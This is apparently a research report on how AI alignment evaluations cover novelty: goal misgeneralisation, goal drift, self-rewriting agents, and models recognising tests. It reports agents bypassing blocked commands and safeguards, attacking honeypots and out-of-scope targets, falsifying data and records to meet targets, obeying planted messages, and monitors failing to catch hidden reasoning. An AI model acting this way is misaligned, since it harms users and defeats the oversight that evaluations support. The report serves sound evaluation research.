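Persistence explains only part of the harm, since models evidently also differ in which actions they attempt. Without the hand-off tool, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the step limit in well over half of the runs that needed outside help, but made unsafe requests in fewer than 1 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol never reached the limit, yet made unsafe requests in 4.1 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest rate of unsafe requests, at 18.0 percent.

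Greater ability can also make unsafe workarounds more likely. Jha and colleagues found that five of their 13 types of behaviour became more common in newer and larger GPT models, including searching outside the scope of the task and getting around access restrictions. More reasoning did not prevent meltdowns in GPT-5, but it did help GPT-5.4 mini adapt in the AGNI tests. The models and tasks differed, but the results give no reason to assume that a setting that improves adaptation will also improve safety.

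Better adaptation is therefore likely to be safer when it means finding the cause of a problem and a permitted way around it. This need not take long, since the models that adapted best in AGNI averaged only about two more turns on changed tasks than on original ones. When no permitted solution exists, further attempts can only waste effort or cross a boundary, so the safe response is to stop and report the problem. A test with only solvable tasks cannot show whether an agent will do that.

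## Changed goals, of other agents and of the system itself

The tests of changed dynamics alter the environment but keep the task the same. Goals can change too, and "changed goal" has at least four meanings, which the file-summarising agent can illustrate.

Another agent may want something new, as when a colleague who used to check the summaries now wants to keep an embarrassing decision out of them. The principal, meaning the person or organisation the agent works for, may give a new instruction, such as to list unresolved disputes instead. The true measure of success may change without anybody telling the agent, as when the company starts to judge summaries by how well they protect people's names. The agent's learned goal may also differ from the intended one. Suppose the decisions always came in the last paragraph of the notes during training, and the agent learned to condense that paragraph.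 If a new note-taker puts the decisions first, the agent will still condense the last paragraph and its summaries will be wrong, although nobody's wishes have changed.

### How the taxonomies treat goals

The table compares three schemes. Its placements are partly an interpretation, because none of the schemes separates the four meanings.

| What is new or wrong | SAIL-ON's goals level | T-SAL's formal test for goals | NovGrid |
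|---|---|---|---|
| Another agent's aim | Included | Included only if the performance function expresses it | Not covered |
| The principal's instruction | Optional, if a teammate relays it | Included only if the performance function changes | Held fixed |
| The measure of success | Optional, if a teammate communicates the change | Included | Held fixed |
| The system's learned goal | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

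SAIL-ON's goals level is meant to cover changes in other agents' goals, but Molineaux and colleagues note an exception. In domains where teammates already alter the goal, a new directive from a teammate can also count, though evaluators do not have to include such cases.

Under the formal test, a transformation is a goal novelty if it replaces the performance function, which scores the agents. In one CartPole example, the new function rewards an agent for lasting without winning or losing. The test therefore covers new scoring rules for the system itself, which the verbal definition mostly leaves out. An opponent's new aim counts only if the designer writes it into the performance function. The test also does not distinguish announced changes from secret ones, because T-SAL cannot describe observations.

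Balloch and colleagues leave changes of mission and reward out of NovGrid because they are close to continual and multitask learning. They also count everything outside the agent's decision-making model, including the agent's body and sensors, as part of the environment. A learned goal belongs to the decision-making model, so NovGrid cannot vary it. The formal model that Thai and colleagues use for Monopoly allows the reward function to change, but none of their three levels of novelty covers such a change.

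### Goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so reaching the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end.

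Their formal definition has two conditions. The reward in the new environment is low, and on average

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Here τ is the agent's path through the environment. The left side is the probability of that path averaged over agents that pursue various rewards, and the right side is its average probability under policies that have no goal. An agent with a goal is much more likely than one without to run directly to the far wall, but it is not much more likely to jump aimlessly.

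The table shows four of their experiments and one from Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*.

| Task | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere the agent can reach | The agent usually goes to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | The agent goes to the top right corner |
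| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | The agent chooses the gem 89 percent of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys; reward for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | The agent usually collects every key before opening the remaining chests |
| Coloured spheres | A partner visits the spheres in the right order | The partner visits them in a wrong order | The agent follows the partner |

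The designers' goals did not change in any of these tests, but the environments did. The sources do not classify these changes, so the classification here is this report's own. Moving the coin or the cheese counts as an object novelty under T-SAL's formal test, because it replaces the distribution of an object's starting position and that position affects the score. The yellow gem is a class novelty. Reversing the ratio of keys to chests changes only the numbers of familiar objects. The misleading partner is either a new kind of agent or a familiar one with a new aim.

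An evaluator can therefore expose a wrong learned goal by separating two things that always occurred together in training, but it is hard to know which two to separate. The maze with the line also shows that training may not specify the intended goal, since choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers cared more about shape than colour.

More varied training can help. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour, but the agent in the cheese maze still relied on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with another remedy, letting the agent keep learning in the new levels without reward information.

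Shah and colleagues' definition adds that the model must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. When they flipped the agent's view of the spheres upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. With the misleading partner, it moved skilfully but kept following the partner, even though it could observe its negative rewards. It would usually have earned about zero by doing nothing, so its competence made the outcome worse.

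An agent can also cause the change that reveals its wrong goal. In another of Shah and colleagues' tasks, an agent earns rewards for collecting apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. One agent trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

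Gopher, a language model, failed in a similar way. Its prompt contained ten examples of how to evaluate expressions with two unknowns by asking the user for each value. When the expression was 6 + 2, the model responded, "What's 6?"

### New instructions during a task

Language-model agents usually receive their goals as text, so a user can change the goal by sending a message. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested such changes in 165 web tasks on shopping, map, forum and other sites. A simulated user began with an incomplete or mistaken request and later added, corrected or withdrew a detail. By default, the interruption came 60 percent of the way through the agent's original sequence of actions. The final request always matched an existing task in meaning, so the researchers already knew the correct result.

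When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 of the 165 tasks, compared with 22 when it never received the update. Mistral Large 3 completed less than a quarter of them. The failures cannot all be attributed to the interruption, because the baseline is a run without the update rather than one in which the agent had the full request from the start.

Acknowledging a new goal is easier than achieving it. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man et al., 2025) tests agents with simulated customers of banks, shops and airlines who switch from one request to another. It counts an agent as having recovered from a switch if the agent acknowledges the new goal and does not transfer the customer to a person. On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2 percent of the switches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2 percent, but Claude had the higher task score, at 69.9 percent against 59.5 percent.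 These models are now old, but the recovery measure still does not show whether an agent achieved the new goal. It also counts every transfer to a person as a failure, even when a transfer is the safest response.

A new request can interrupt an earlier one without replacing it. In the navigation tasks of *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026), the agent must carry out an inserted task and then return to the unfinished one. An agent that treats every new request as a replacement would abandon the original task.

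### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set one of two goals for the agent, either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no direct instruction to change.

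The main drift score compares an undisturbed run with a run under pressure. It is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in the undisturbed run, minus the same share in the run under pressure. If the shares are 80 and 60 percent, the score is 0.2. With a prompt that simply stated the profit goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift significantly.

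That prompt was not enough when the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to minimising emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Agents were also worse at selling stocks that conflicted with their goal than at buying stocks that served it, so a test that recorded only new purchases would have missed some of the drift.

The length of the history does not seem to be the main cause of drift, which was mostly much lower when the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length. They suspect that agents copy the pattern of earlier actions, but they call their evidence only suggestive. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, identifies another mechanism, context compaction, in which software compresses the agent's history to save space.

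Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that this kind of pressure caused almost no drift over 30 steps in any of the newer models they tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then had the models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Most models recovered much better in a second setting, a simulated emergency department, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

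Menon and colleagues also changed the assigned goal. After 15 steps, they rewrote the system prompt from maximising profit to minimising emissions, without sending a message about the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models generally switched to minimising emissions.

An agent that continues as before therefore passes the pressure test but fails the reversal test. A low drift score does not show that an agent will accept a legitimate change of goal, and Menon and colleagues warn that agents more robust to drift may also be less corrigible.

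Whether a deviation counts as drift depends on who has the authority to change the goal. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and a series of 12 requests. One rule was to export user records without anonymising them, under an authorised data agreement. GPT-5 mini followed this rule until the researchers added code comments in favour of privacy, then broke it in nearly every case. It almost never broke the opposite rule, which required anonymisation, even when the comments were against it. Grok Code Fast 1 did break the anonymisation rule under such pressure.

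In one comment, the supposed authors reported that outside auditors had found a critical privacy problem and prohibited raw exports from then on. If the comment were genuine, it could be a new instruction from the principal, or evidence that the company now judged the work differently. If an attacker wrote it, an agent that obeyed would be letting an outsider override its instructions. The agent would write the same code in both cases, and the test would count it as a violation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that testers still lack a general criterion for separating acceptable adaptation from goal drift.

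### Objectives that conflict from the start

An agent can also abandon a constraint when no goal has changed, because two of its objectives conflicted from the start. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in which a performance target puts pressure on an ethical, legal or safety constraint. In one, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. Another 25 have a laboratory value of 10.5, above the limit of 10.0. MiniMax-M2.7 had no evidence that these values were wrong, but it called them probable data-entry errors and overwrote all 25 records.

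The rate of intentional violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20. Claude's 80 runs came from only 40 scenarios, so the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate across such scenarios is 8.8 percent. Li and colleagues say that the benchmark can be used to compare models on these scenarios but not to estimate how often incidents occur in use.

Each scenario has one version that demands the target and another that only describes it as desirable. The softer wording did not reliably lower the violation rate. gpt-oss-120b's rate fell from 45.0 to 27.5 percent, but GPT-5.5's was 25.0 percent with the softer wording and 17.5 percent with the demand. GPT-5.5's difference is only three runs out of 40, so it may be chance.

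### Agents that rewrite their own rules

Some agents save lessons from one task for use in later ones. For example, if a user asks for more complete travel plans, the agent might save a rule to always include full details, and that rule might later lead it to send a client the user's medical appointments. In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) call this kind of failure endogenous misalignment and test for it in a simulated personal assistant. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can change one of three things: its standing instructions, the way it handles memory, or its tools and skills.

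SEABench has 48 sequences, each with five tasks during which the agent can update itself, followed by five safety tests with updating turned off. The first five tasks contain no instruction to weaken a safeguard, and every safety test has a safe solution. SEABench compares the agent with a matching one that never updates itself.

Across three models, the agents that updated themselves completed 47.2 percent of the later tasks, compared with 35.7 percent for the agents without updates. The updated agents also failed 316 of the 720 safety tests, while the agents without updates failed none. This contrast is partly due to test selection, because the researchers started with tests that the agent without updates had passed and used software to search for rewritten versions that only the updated agent would fail.

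Counting every version the software tried gives a fairer comparison. Updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32 percent, and agents without updates failed 833, or 24 percent. The difference is statistically significant and suggests that the updates did harm. But the software was searching for failures of the updated agent, so these figures do not estimate how often such failures would occur in ordinary use.

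Updates to tools and skills led to failures in 56 percent of the selected tests, compared with 39 percent for standing instructions and 37 percent for memory. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only on request instead of by default. Other updates treated a user's wish for speed or completeness as permission to skip a confirmation.

Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. For Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 percent of the failures caused by changed instructions or memory, but only 55 percent of those caused by changed tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the defect is inside the tool.

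### Whether a failure of the agent is a novelty

One could object that a taxonomy of environments should omit wrong learned goals because they are failures of the agent, not novelties. In CoinRun, "the coin moved" fully describes the change. Listing "the agent pursues the wrong goal" as a second type of novelty would confuse the change with its result. It would also make the novelty depend on the agent, since an agent that had learned to seek the coin could play the same altered levels without any goal failure.

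This objection holds for CoinRun but not for new instructions or new measures of success, which come from outside the agent. Balloch and colleagues agree that changes to an agent's goal and reward are important in the real world, but they leave such changes to future work.

The boundary between agent and environment is also less clear for language-model agents. Das and colleagues' agents rewrite instructions and tools that are outside the model's weights. If "the agent" means only the model, a rewritten instruction file is a change in its environment, much like a new system prompt, but if the term also covers the model's files, the change is internal. When several agents work in turn, one agent's failure can become part of another's environment, as GPT-4o mini's record of bad investments did for the models that took over from it.

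A reasonable solution is to classify changes and failures separately, though this suggestion does not come from these sources. A moved coin, a new instruction and a rewritten file are changes, whoever makes them. Getting stuck, pursuing the wrong goal and skipping a required confirmation are failures. An evaluator who records only the change and the success rate will know that the agent missed the coin after it moved, but not whether the agent was unable to reach it or was pursuing a different goal.

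## Undisclosed novelty and models that recognise tests

A change can be precisely defined and still not be unexpected. If the developers of a CoinRun agent know that a test will move the coin, they can move it in training too, and a good score then shows only that the agent was trained on the change. For this reason, the SAIL-ON programme kept its novelties secret from the people who built the agents. Alignment evaluations need similar protection, but they have a further problem because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

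### SAIL-ON's trial design

Before a trial, the agent under test and a baseline agent with no special means of handling novelty both learn from normal cases. In the trial, each agent attempts a series of cases once each, in a fixed order. The first cases are normal. A novelty then appears at a point the agent does not know in advance and stays for the rest of the trial.

*Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* (Pinto, Renz and colleagues, 2022) sets out this protocol in detail. After each case, the agent reports the probability that the environment has changed, and a probability above the agent's chosen threshold counts as a detection. As in *NovPhy*, the agent starts every trial from its initial state. In the programme's Monopoly tests, a trial was 100 games against three standard opponents, and the novelty began during one of the games.

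The programme also separated the teams that created the novelties from the teams that built the agents, an arrangement Holder and colleagues call a firewall. In earlier research, the same people had often done both, so the novelties were not truly unanticipated. Each agent also had to work in several domains, which made it harder to tailor an agent to one game.

### Measuring detection and reaction

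A trial counts as correctly detected if the agent reports a change after it happens and never before. The programme measured the share of correctly detected trials, the share with a false alarm, and the average number of changed cases before a correct detection.

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. Suppose 90 of a trial's 100 cases come after the change, and an agent reports a change from the first case. It is right about 90 percent of the cases, although it has detected nothing. It would score 50 percent on balanced accuracy, which averages the results for normal and changed cases, and zero on the share of correctly detected trials.

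Two measures describe how well the agent copes:

reaction ratio = agent's score after the change / baseline's score before it

improvement share = agent's score after the change / (agent's score after + baseline's score after)

Suppose the baseline scores 0.8 before the change and 0.3 after it, while the adaptive agent scores 0.6 after it. The reaction ratio is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so the agent reaches three quarters of the baseline's score before the change. The improvement share is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.67, compared with 0.5 for an agent with no advantage over the baseline.

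An agent that was resilient to the change from the start could get the same two results without adapting. The programme therefore also calculated the improvement share separately for the first and last tenth of the changed cases. The share would hardly change for a resilient agent but would rise for one that adapts. For example, if an agent scores 0.3 at first and 0.7 at the end while the baseline stays at 0.3, its share rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

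Published figures are comparable only if they use the same formula. Pinto and colleagues divide the agent's later score by the sum of that score and the baseline's earlier one. In the example, this gives 0.6 / 1.4, or 0.43. Holder and colleagues use the same name for a different measure, the ratio of 0.75.

### What the programme learned

Holder and colleagues found that reacting well to novelty did not depend directly on detecting it accurately. The results in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* are consistent with this. The Monopoly agent won 76.5 percent of games without novelty. It won 81.6 percent with the hardest changes to how the game represents things, although its detection accuracy was only 32 percent, and 61.5 percent with the hardest changes to the attributes of familiar things, where its detection accuracy was 75 percent.

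The changes differed, and some may have helped the agent, so these figures do not show that detection is useless. A better comparison would keep the change the same and vary only whether the agent knows about it. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* lists such a condition, called "given detection", for its image, document and activity-recognition tasks. The command-line tests with AGNI included a similar comparison, in which a description of the change recovered most of the lost success.

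Tests on image classifiers are a poor guide to how an agent with tools will cope with a change. The agent can investigate the change and observe the results of its actions, whereas a classifier has to ask somebody for the correct labels.

Secrecy also made it hard for reviewers to verify results that depended on hidden novelties, but Holder and colleagues still consider secrecy essential. Alignment evaluators have the same dilemma. If they publish a scenario, others can check it, but it can also enter the training data of later models.

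### How separate alignment tests are from training

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an unusually specific account of this relationship. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026 and added much of the account six days later. The tests differ in how closely they resemble the training.

OpenAI built two of the tests after Astra's training had finished, so neither could have been in its training data. In one, a second model that reviews risky commands has just blocked an action, and Astra must not retry it or get around the reviewer. In the other, Astra meets a barrier in its environment, such as an "access denied" error.

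The honeypot test, a staged temptation, came after an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems while working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and planted a second copy of the "flag", the piece of data that proves success, in surrounding infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. OpenAI's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks but included no environments built to imitate this test or the incident, so the test measures whether the effect of that training carries over to the honeypot problems.

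The tests in realistic work settings are closer to Astra's training. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to ask the user first. Some of these tests give Astra that policy.

Building a test after training meets only part of SAIL-ON's secrecy condition. The test cannot have influenced the model's training, but the same company chose what to train against and what to test, and it knew about the incident when it designed the honeypot. The protection is temporary, because a developer can use the results to train its next model. The two tests built after training also start at the barrier, without the run of normal cases that begins a SAIL-ON trial, so they do not show whether a model would notice a barrier that appeared halfway through a long job.

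Tests by outside groups come closer to the firewall. AISI designed its own simulation of difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to get malicious code into simulated open-source projects. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs.

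### Why one failure disappeared and others only declined

Critics of the system card compared its results across tests. The rate of attacks on the honeypot fell from 55.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, to zero for Astra. By the critics' count, bad outcomes in realistic work settings became only two to three times rarer, though the card's figures are more varied.

| Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) | Reduction |
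|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking the honeypot | 55.4 | 0 | To zero |
| Trying to get around a blocked command | 5 | 0 | To zero |
| Working around a warning or barrier | 64 | 19 | 3.4-fold |
| Misaligned outcome at work, without the confirmation policy | 18.8 | 3.4 | 5.5-fold |
| Misaligned outcome at work, with the policy | 8.0 | 3.0 | 2.7-fold |
| Severe flag in simulated coding work | 0.135 | 0.063 | 2.1-fold |

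The critics' figure is right for work settings with the confirmation policy, which is the default for users, but not for work settings without it. The last row comes from replaying 54,218 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, for which Sol received 73 severe flags and Astra 34. Sol's honeypot figure also depends on the version of the test, while Astra's was zero each time. Sol's was 59.6 percent in an updated version, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48 percent for a test of the same kind.

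One interpretation is that Astra learned to avoid only the kind of attack that had caused a public incident, while the motives behind it persisted and show up elsewhere. AISI's result is the best evidence for this. Its exercises resembled the honeypot test in involving hard hacking problems and repeated failure, but Astra still attacked targets outside the exercise in 12 percent of runs when the rules didn't address this. In the simulated coding work, Astra was also flagged more often for searching for credentials.

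However, Astra also improved greatly over Sol on tests other than hacking, which a fix aimed only at the honeypot would not explain. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave both models a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When a search tool was broken, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to report it.

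The other interpretation is that the tests measure different things. Attacking the honeypot takes substantial effort and is plainly outside the task. The work tests contain ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, so a model can cause harm through a mistake. The breakdown of the work test results partly supports this interpretation. Without the confirmation policy, cases of weakened security fell from 8.1 percent to zero and destructive actions from 2.9 percent to zero. Unauthorised transactions, where the limits of permission may be less clear, fell from 38.0 to 6.8 percent.

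This also helps explain why the ratio is smaller with the policy. The policy cut Sol's rate by more than half but barely changed Astra's, perhaps because Astra had already learned to behave that way. Comparing them with the policy in place leaves out much of that improvement.

Yet some of Astra's remaining failures were not innocent mistakes. In one replayed coding task, a safeguard allowed deployment only from the main version of the code, so Astra added an exception to the safeguard and tried to deploy. Both interpretations are probably partly right. To separate them, an outside team could plant equally clear forbidden shortcuts in ordinary office tasks. If Astra avoided those too, the fix would look general.

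### New in content, familiar as a test

A third possibility is that Astra recognised the honeypot test as a test. The situation could look staged even if it contained software Astra had never encountered.

Boult and colleagues do not discuss this case, but in their terms the difference comes from the choice of dissimilarity measure. The honeypot may count as novel under a measure that compares tools, files and tasks, but as very close to earlier tests under one that compares signs of staging, such as a convenient temptation or an invented company. To a model that notices the staging, a blocked action can seem like a faux novelty, which is a change in the observations but not in the real world.

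Writing more variants of a scenario changes only the first kind of familiarity. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on a set of extreme scenarios, involving acts like blackmail and attempted murder. The set consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios, and the model clearly expressed awareness in all three that it was being tested. Anthropic expected that the model was also aware of the test in runs where it did not mention it.

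SAIL-ON did not need to stop agents from recognising that they were being tested. Pinto and colleagues assume that agents know a change will happen once in each trial. The programme hid what would change and when, but it did not hide the trial itself, and a Monopoly agent had no reason to play differently because it was in one. An alignment evaluation, however, is supposed to predict behaviour outside tests, so a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test can pass without being safe.

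Keeping tests out of the training data does not solve the problem either. In March 2026, OpenAI described a stage of its o3 model's reinforcement learning that was aimed at capabilities and included no alignment environments. Over that stage, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. Training that rewards a model for working out how a task is graded may therefore teach it to recognise tests it has never seen.

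*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test by recalling a known benchmark and inferring from the context that somebody is testing a particular ability. A new set of questions prevents a model from recalling the benchmark, but the model can still infer from the context that it is being tested.

### Measuring recognition

The most direct way to test whether models can recognise evaluations is to ask them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. For each model, they chose up to five questions that best brought out its ability to tell the two apart. The models rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Within each of the three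 commercial families, the newest model did best. The researchers treat these results as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted, because a model that can tell when asked may not think about it otherwise.

A second method counts how often models mention a test in their written reasoning. This gives a lower limit on how often they recognise one, and the count can fall as recognition rises. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent, but the rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent.

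Researchers could in principle look for unspoken recognition in a model's internal activity. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tested whether three families of methods for reading internal activity could predict the sign before it appeared, and none did so reliably.

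Whether the trained model printed the sign also depended heavily on format. When its instructions identified it as the kind of model that prints the sign, it did so for over 99 percent of questions in two standard question-and-answer benchmarks, but almost never in two tests of harmful behaviour by agents. The model may not have recognised the agent tests as tests, or the training may have failed to link the sign to less obvious clues.

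Recent commercial models often mention that they are being tested. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalised awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models. It also found significant rates in Claude Mythos 5 and warned that the model did not always verbalise its awareness. In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at its second-highest level of reasoning effort, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same level. At the highest level, Astra's rate was 50.6 percent. Because of this awareness and a testing period of only three days, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

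*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were not reliable.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. In the honeypot test, OpenAI found that Sol discussed the trap's construction in its reasoning, yet attacked the trap in more than half of runs. Astra's reasoning about the test mostly concerned whether the task was deliberately impossible. The awareness expressed in their written reasoning therefore does not explain the difference between the two models. Unstated awareness might explain it, especially as OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning revealed about theirs.

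Studies that manipulate models' awareness of being tested disagree about how much it affects behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues review experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another experiment in which it had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports experiments on 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured.

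Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's exercises were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked targets only when it correctly concluded they were fake, the 60 attacks would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour on the real internet. But AISI notes that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope. Because models can make this mistake, their belief that a target is fake is not a reliable safeguard.

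When OpenAI analyses its tests, it therefore distinguishes metagaming, which is any reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the model, from the narrower case of oversight gaming, in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. The distinction is useful, but a second model has to classify each case from the first model's written reasoning, which may omit the real cause of its behaviour.

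A decline in metagaming is hard to interpret. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify a log, later training reduced metagaming from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of runs and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest or to stop writing about the test.

### The effect of more realistic tests

Models recognise tests much less often under Deployment Simulation, which replays real tasks with a new model, but they still sometimes do. Astra showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of the replayed coding tasks and Sol in 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original sessions. The original sessions came from a mix of models, so OpenAI puts more weight on a direct comparison, in which Sol had to pick the real session from a pair. Sol mistook Astra's simulated session for the real one 42.6 percent of the time, whereas guessing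 would produce that error 50 percent of the time.

OpenAI also compared the two models on only the tasks in which neither mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57 percent fewer severe flags than Sol, a slightly larger reduction than the 53 percent across all tasks. This is good evidence that expressed awareness of being tested did not produce the improvement, although unexpressed awareness could still have done so.

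The model in the original conversation can affect how realistic a replay looks. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that conversations written by Claude models looked more like real use to every model they tested, including those from other companies. Replacing up to nine final messages did not remove the effect. They recommend using conversations from the same model family as the model under test, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-5.4 on conversations with GPT-5.2.

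Controlling what is new in a test also makes it harder to keep the test realistic. For example, a directory rarely becomes read-only halfway through an ordinary coding session. If an evaluator introduces this fault, the tool's error message, the file system and everything the agent can look up afterwards must be consistent, or the agent may recognise the test before it deals with the fault.

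## Which kinds of novelty current alignment evaluations test

Researchers have tested AI agents on all four kinds of novelty, but rarely in the same evaluation. Many of the experiments measured competence instead of alignment. The alignment evaluations that developers and outside groups run on current models cover the four kinds very unevenly.

### A coverage table

The table below compares eight families of alignment evaluation. The classification is this report's own, based on published descriptions of the tests. "Varied on purpose" means the designers deliberately included this kind of novelty in the cases, so they can report how models handle it. "Present by chance" means the case generator can produce it, but nobody controls or counts it. "Held fixed" means the published description gives no way for it to arise. Novelty here is relative to the ordinary version of the same task, because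 outsiders don't know what was in the models' training data.

| Evaluation family | New case of a familiar kind | New kind of object, tool or agent | Changed dynamics | Changed goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits by an auditor model, such as Petri | Varied on purpose | Present by chance | Present by chance | Present by chance |
| Petrova and Burden's scenario suite | Varied on purpose | Present by chance | Held fixed | Varied on purpose |
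| Replayed conversations and coding tasks | Varied on purpose | Present by chance | Present by chance | Present by chance |
| OpenAI's tests of blocked actions and warnings | Varied on purpose | Present by chance | Varied on purpose | Held fixed |
| OpenAI's honeypot test | Varied on purpose | Varied on purpose | Held fixed | Held fixed |
| OpenAI's tests in realistic work settings | Varied on purpose | Present by chance | Present by chance | Held fixed |
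| OpenAI's message-board test | Held fixed | Varied on purpose | Held fixed | Varied on purpose |
| Simulated break-outs (Anthropic, AISI) | Varied on purpose | Varied on purpose | Varied on purpose | Held fixed |

Some of these marks are debatable. Petrova and Burden's suite gets credit for changed goals because its 103 corrigibility scenarios include valid corrections and shutdowns. OpenAI repeatedly revised the message-board test to provoke bad behaviour. In this test, an agent with a browsing task finds a board where other agents have left messages encouraging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. The board is a new kind of object, and the agents that left the messages want something the user does not. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none.

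The marks for changed dynamics are generous. OpenAI's tests of blocked actions and warnings start when the model meets the barrier, and the published descriptions of these tests and of the simulated break-outs don't mention a matched version in which the usual action works. If "varied on purpose" required such a comparison, no test in the table would qualify for that mark under changed dynamics. Some research experiments do make such comparisons. Yu and colleagues gave models a bank-transfer tool, Jha and colleagues introduced ordinary errors, and Menon and colleagues rewrote an agent's goal halfway through its work. But each experiment focused on one kind of change, mostly in models that are no longer current.

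The gaps in the table leave room for several failures that a good result would not rule out:

- A model misuses a tool that did not exist when users had the replayed conversations, for example by changing a colleague's pay.
- A backup system stops working halfway through a job, and the agent goes on deleting files as if the backups existed.
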